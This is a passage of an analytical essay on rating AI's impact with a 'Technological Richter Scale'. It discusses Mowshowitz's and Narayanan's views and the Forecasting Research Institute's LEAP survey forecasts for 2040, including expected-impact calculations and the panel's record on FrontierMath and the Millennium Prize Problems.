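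Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the assessment as confirmation. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away and that he would expect it to kill everyone, although the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. The doubled pace supports the idea that capable AI leads to more capable AI, but it doesn't show that the loop will continue without people or that hospitals and governments will change any faster. Still, Narayanan named this discontinuity as the limit of his own framework, so both sides agree on what to watch.

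### A 10 that arrives late

People can also accept that adoption will be slow and still expect AI to reach level 10. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* predicts "Richter 10.0 AI" within 50 years, although its author, who works at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects. The term covers AI that can do nearly anything people can, robots that are about as good as people at physical work, and major advances in materials and manufacturing.

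To show how AI might get around human bottlenecks, the author imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building copies of themselves, with no permits to obtain and no workers worried about losing their jobs. The number of robots doubles every year for ten years and then every six months, reaching ten trillion by 2075. The arithmetic is correct, but the scenario assumes the hardest part, a robot economy that can repair and reproduce itself without human help.

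The essay also relies on a graph in which world output seems to grow ever faster. One reader objected that on a logarithmic scale, growth since 1950 is simply exponential, with no rise in the growth rate. Even so, the essay exposes a gap in the argument about stopping, because ratings have no dates attached. The same technology could be an 8 in 2040 and a 10 in 2075.

### Size and danger

Mowshowitz's favourite use for the scale is getting people to say what they disagree about. Most of the sensible arguments he hears against catastrophe are really arguments that AI will never reach level 10. He would like people who make them to say that they expect about an 8.0 and would be very worried about a 9 or more. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, likewise treat whether human-level general AI will transform society as the question that comes first. They consider it a philosophical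 disagreement about how technology changes history, and if that is right, more test results won't settle it.

The exercise works well for extinction and AI takeover, which belong at level 10, but less well for other harms, because answering "about an 8" rules out very few of them. Cars are an 8, and road crashes kill more than a million people a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies did, such as inequality, and they note that chatbots' effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers. Mowshowitz concedes that AI at level 8 might enable some highly disruptive technology against which nobody has a defence.

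Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the second half of the statement. They think keeping advanced AI under control isn't particularly hard and doesn't require first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They note that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept either set alone, for example by agreeing that AI will spread slowly but still thinking it will be dangerous when it does.

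A single rating also hides uncertainty. Weatherby and Recht (2024), in *The Bookmaker*, a hostile review of *On the Edge*, mocked the idea of turning everything into numbers, and "8.0" does suggest more precision than anyone has. But more numbers would help here. Someone whose best guess is an 8 may still give a 10 a 5% chance, and that small chance outweighs the 8 in expected value. Judging how worried that person should be requires a probability for each level.

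## What experts forecast when asked to use the scale

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked hundreds of people to assign a probability to each level of Silver's scale. It included the scale in the first round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey it has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's design and early results. Narayanan, who expects AI to change society slowly, is a coauthor. The institute repeated the question in spring 2026, so the results show how opinions changed over nine months.

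### The panel and the question

In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey. They included 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were highly accurate. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

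In the first round, 28% of the experts who joined the panel had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Many effective altruists worry about AI catastrophe, so having too many of them on the panel could inflate the forecasts for level 10. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had invited, and the main results barely changed.

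Panellists had to divide 100% among levels 5 to 10 to forecast AI's "net impact on human society" at the end of 2040. The date removes the ambiguity in Silver's undated ratings.

| Level | LEAP's label | LEAP's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards; social media |
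| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity; automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture; the wheel; the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

Silver describes level 8 technologies only as candidates for technology of the century, so one century can have several. LEAP dropped that qualifier, although it still gives two examples. At level 9, it added the Industrial Revolution, Silver's own comparison for his middle case, and left out nuclear weapons, his most debatable example. At level 10, it replaced AI's takeover from humans with the rise of humans, so panellists could choose a 10 without having a takeover in mind.

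The word "net" may be a bigger change. Silver rates the size of an effect, whether good or bad, but "net impact" normally means benefits minus harms. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases and also wreck many democracies might answer 9 if they rate the size of the effect, as Silver does, and 6 if they subtract the harms. At least one panellist seems to have been thinking of benefits, since they justified a low forecast by asking how AI would deliver things people want, such as better and cheaper healthcare.

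Nobody knows how many others read the question that way, but that reading could affect comparisons between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. If some people subtracted harms from benefits, part of the gap between the public's ratings and the experts' reflects the public's greater pessimism about AI, not a belief that it will matter less.

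The institute will never score these answers because it considers the question "inherently subjective". It pays prizes for accuracy on questions it can score, but here it offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations, so panellists had no financial incentive to be accurate.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the wording of a different LEAP question in 2025. That question offered a choice between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the post objected that even the slow scenario assumed very capable AI. It also noted that panellists had predicted what share of the panel would pick each scenario, but the institute had reported this as a probability. The institute corrected its wording. One of LEAP's authors replied that the TRS question covers a fuller range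 of outcomes. This is fair, since the scale's lowest level covers inventions as minor as a brand of windshield wipers. Panellists also give their probabilities directly on the TRS question.

### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at level 9 or above in 2040 and a 16% chance that it would be at level 6 or below. They considered level 8 the most likely outcome. The public considered level 7 the most likely and gave a 22% chance to level 9 or above.

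In April and May 2026, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

| Level in 2040 | Public, 2025 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 57% | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 21% | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| 9 or 10 | 22% | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

The experts' probability is now spread almost evenly over the three rows. Silver's bearish case for AI was on the border between 7 and 8, and experts see a nearly one in three chance that AI will be below it in 2040. Their 11% for level 10 is within the 10 to 20% that Silver's numbers imply if catastrophe happens only at that level, though his estimate has no deadline.

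Experts also think AI is about twice as likely to be a 9 as a 10 in 2040. This suggests that many of them can imagine AI at level 9 without a takeover or a singularity soon after, whereas Mowshowitz expects a 9 to lead quickly to a 10. The forecast doesn't necessarily contradict him, because some panellists may expect a 9 to arrive only shortly before 2040.

The experts also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined for this question as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, well below the 35% chance of level 9 or above. This also suggests that the experts, as a group,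 think AI could rival the wheel or the Industrial Revolution before it can do nearly all desk work that well.

Some people answered only one of the two rounds, so changes in opinion are clearest among those who answered both. Among them, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. On a scale where each level has ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 multiplies impact by about 1.6 and a rise of 0.39 by about 2.5.

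Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which these averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. So about a quarter of participants changed their estimate of AI's impact by more than a factor of ten in nine months.

Forecasts of the most likely level shifted more clearly. Among experts who answered twice, the share who considered an 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose a 7 in 2025 (38%) and an 8 in 2026 (43%).

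### Why panellists disagree

Panellists disagree about AI's present level as well as its future one. In the explanations they wrote in 2025, most high forecasters thought AI had already passed level 6, and many thought it had reached 7. A few argued that it was already at 8 in advanced economies, citing its effects on geopolitics, energy planning, education and biomedical research. Low forecasters often put it at 5 or 6, seeing it as an extension of the internet or a much better search engine. From 7, AI would need to rise only one level by 2040 to reach 8, and some thought it would do so even if current trends continued slowly.

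The high forecasters mainly argue that intelligence is unlike any earlier technology, because AI adds to human intelligence now and will eventually surpass it. They also expect AI to improve AI. One thought that AI might force societies to adopt a new economic model, as the Industrial Revolution helped to bring in capitalism, and rated that outcome a 9. A sceptic replied that level 10 would require sustained exponential growth, whereas growth in nature, such as bacterial growth, follows an S-curve and levels off.

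Many low forecasters accept that AI will improve but expect bottlenecks elsewhere. One compared the economy to shipping. If world trade suddenly grew, the Suez and Panama canals would become far more costly obstacles, and the economy may contain thousands of similar bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up. This is a good argument against a quick jump to level 9, but it is weaker for 2040 than for 2030, because people have a strong reason to remove expensive bottlenecks.

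Both sides can find evidence in history. One sceptic estimated that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and computers about 25. The internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. By the end of 2040, ChatGPT will have been out for 18 years, which is longer than the integrated circuit took but shorter than computers or the internet did. Forecasters with high estimates answer that people are adopting AI much faster than those technologies.

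Experts' forecasts differ surprisingly little by profession. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs across LEAP's questions about AI progress and impact. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences, but economists as a group don't look especially sceptical and industry staff don't look especially excited.

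### The average level and the average impact

The experts' average level is about 8, but the average impact implied by their 2026 forecasts is above 9. The difference comes from the logarithm. To find the average impact, take a level 8 technology as one unit, so that a 9 counts as 10 units and a 10 as 100, then multiply each by its probability:

- Level 10: 0.11 × 100 = 11
- Level 9: 0.24 × 10 = 2.4
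- Level 8: 0.35 × 1 = 0.35
- Level 7 or below: at most 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03

The total is about 13.8 units, which converts back to 8 + log₁₀(13.8), or about 9.1 on the scale. Level 10 accounts for 80% of the total, although experts gave it only an 11% probability. The superforecasters' answers give an average impact of about 9.0, and level 10 accounts for 76% of their total.

Averaging the levels treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, although the second step is a hundred times larger in impact. If experts moved all their probability for level 7 or below to level 8, the expected impact would rise by only 2%. Moving a third of a percentage point from level 9 to level 10 would have about the same effect.

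Both averages are legitimate. A company planning for the most likely future should look at the levels, which centre on 8, while a government that wants to know how much is at stake should care more about the average impact. Silver reasoned similarly when he rated nuclear weapons a 9 based on a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

The 9.1 is fragile, however, because it depends heavily on the small probability assigned to level 10. The LEAP critic mentioned an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. Level 10 is much broader than extinction, so its probability should be less sensitive to the format. But if the true figure were 3% and the other eight percentage points belonged at level 9, the average impact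 would fall by about half, to 8.8, while the average level would drop by less than 0.1.

The calculation also assumes that panellists had Silver's factor of ten in mind. The institute told them that the scale was "roughly logarithmic" but didn't give a factor in the question. If they assumed each level had three times the impact of the one below, level 10 would account for a little under half of the average impact.

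### The panel's record in mathematics

Nobody can check the TRS forecasts, but some of the same panel's other forecasts can already be compared with what happened. In 2025 the institute asked the panel to forecast AI's best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The best score at the time was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

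The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had scored 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. Todd, who is on the panel and was more optimistic than most, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different survey, in which the median forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath score was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. In the forecasts for 2040, small errors about the pace of progress can add up over fifteen years.

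LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd credits AI with solving one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

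The panel's 60% forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the timing. Its 10% forecast for 2027 partly reflected the rules for resolving the question, as well as the mathematics. A yes answer requires the Clay Institute to report a solution, and most of a panel of five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably necessary. Some panellists gave low numbers because the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years, so the official answer for 2027 could still be no.

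These results suggest that the panel's TRS forecasts may also be too low, at least where panellists based them on slow AI progress. The results are much weaker evidence against panellists who expected AI to improve quickly but society to adapt slowly. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check the answers, and a proof doesn't need approval from a hospital or a court.

The panel did better on measures closer to what the scale rates. Most forecasters expected 4% of work tasks to be AI-assisted by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss. Todd notes that most also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

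A few early results can't establish how reliable the panel's forecasts for 2040 are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. FrontierMath and the prize problems also test much the same ability, so they aren't fully independent checks on the panel.

The second round of TRS forecasts closed on 11 May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result. If panellists expect such news to raise their ratings in the next round, they should raise them now, because no one should be able to predict which way a good forecast will be revised. The institute plans to compare people's accuracy on short-term questions with their long-run forecasts. If the panellists who were least surprised by the FrontierMath results also give AI higher levels, their ratings will deserve somewhat more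 weight, although people who are good at predicting benchmark scores may not be as good at predicting how quickly a society changes.
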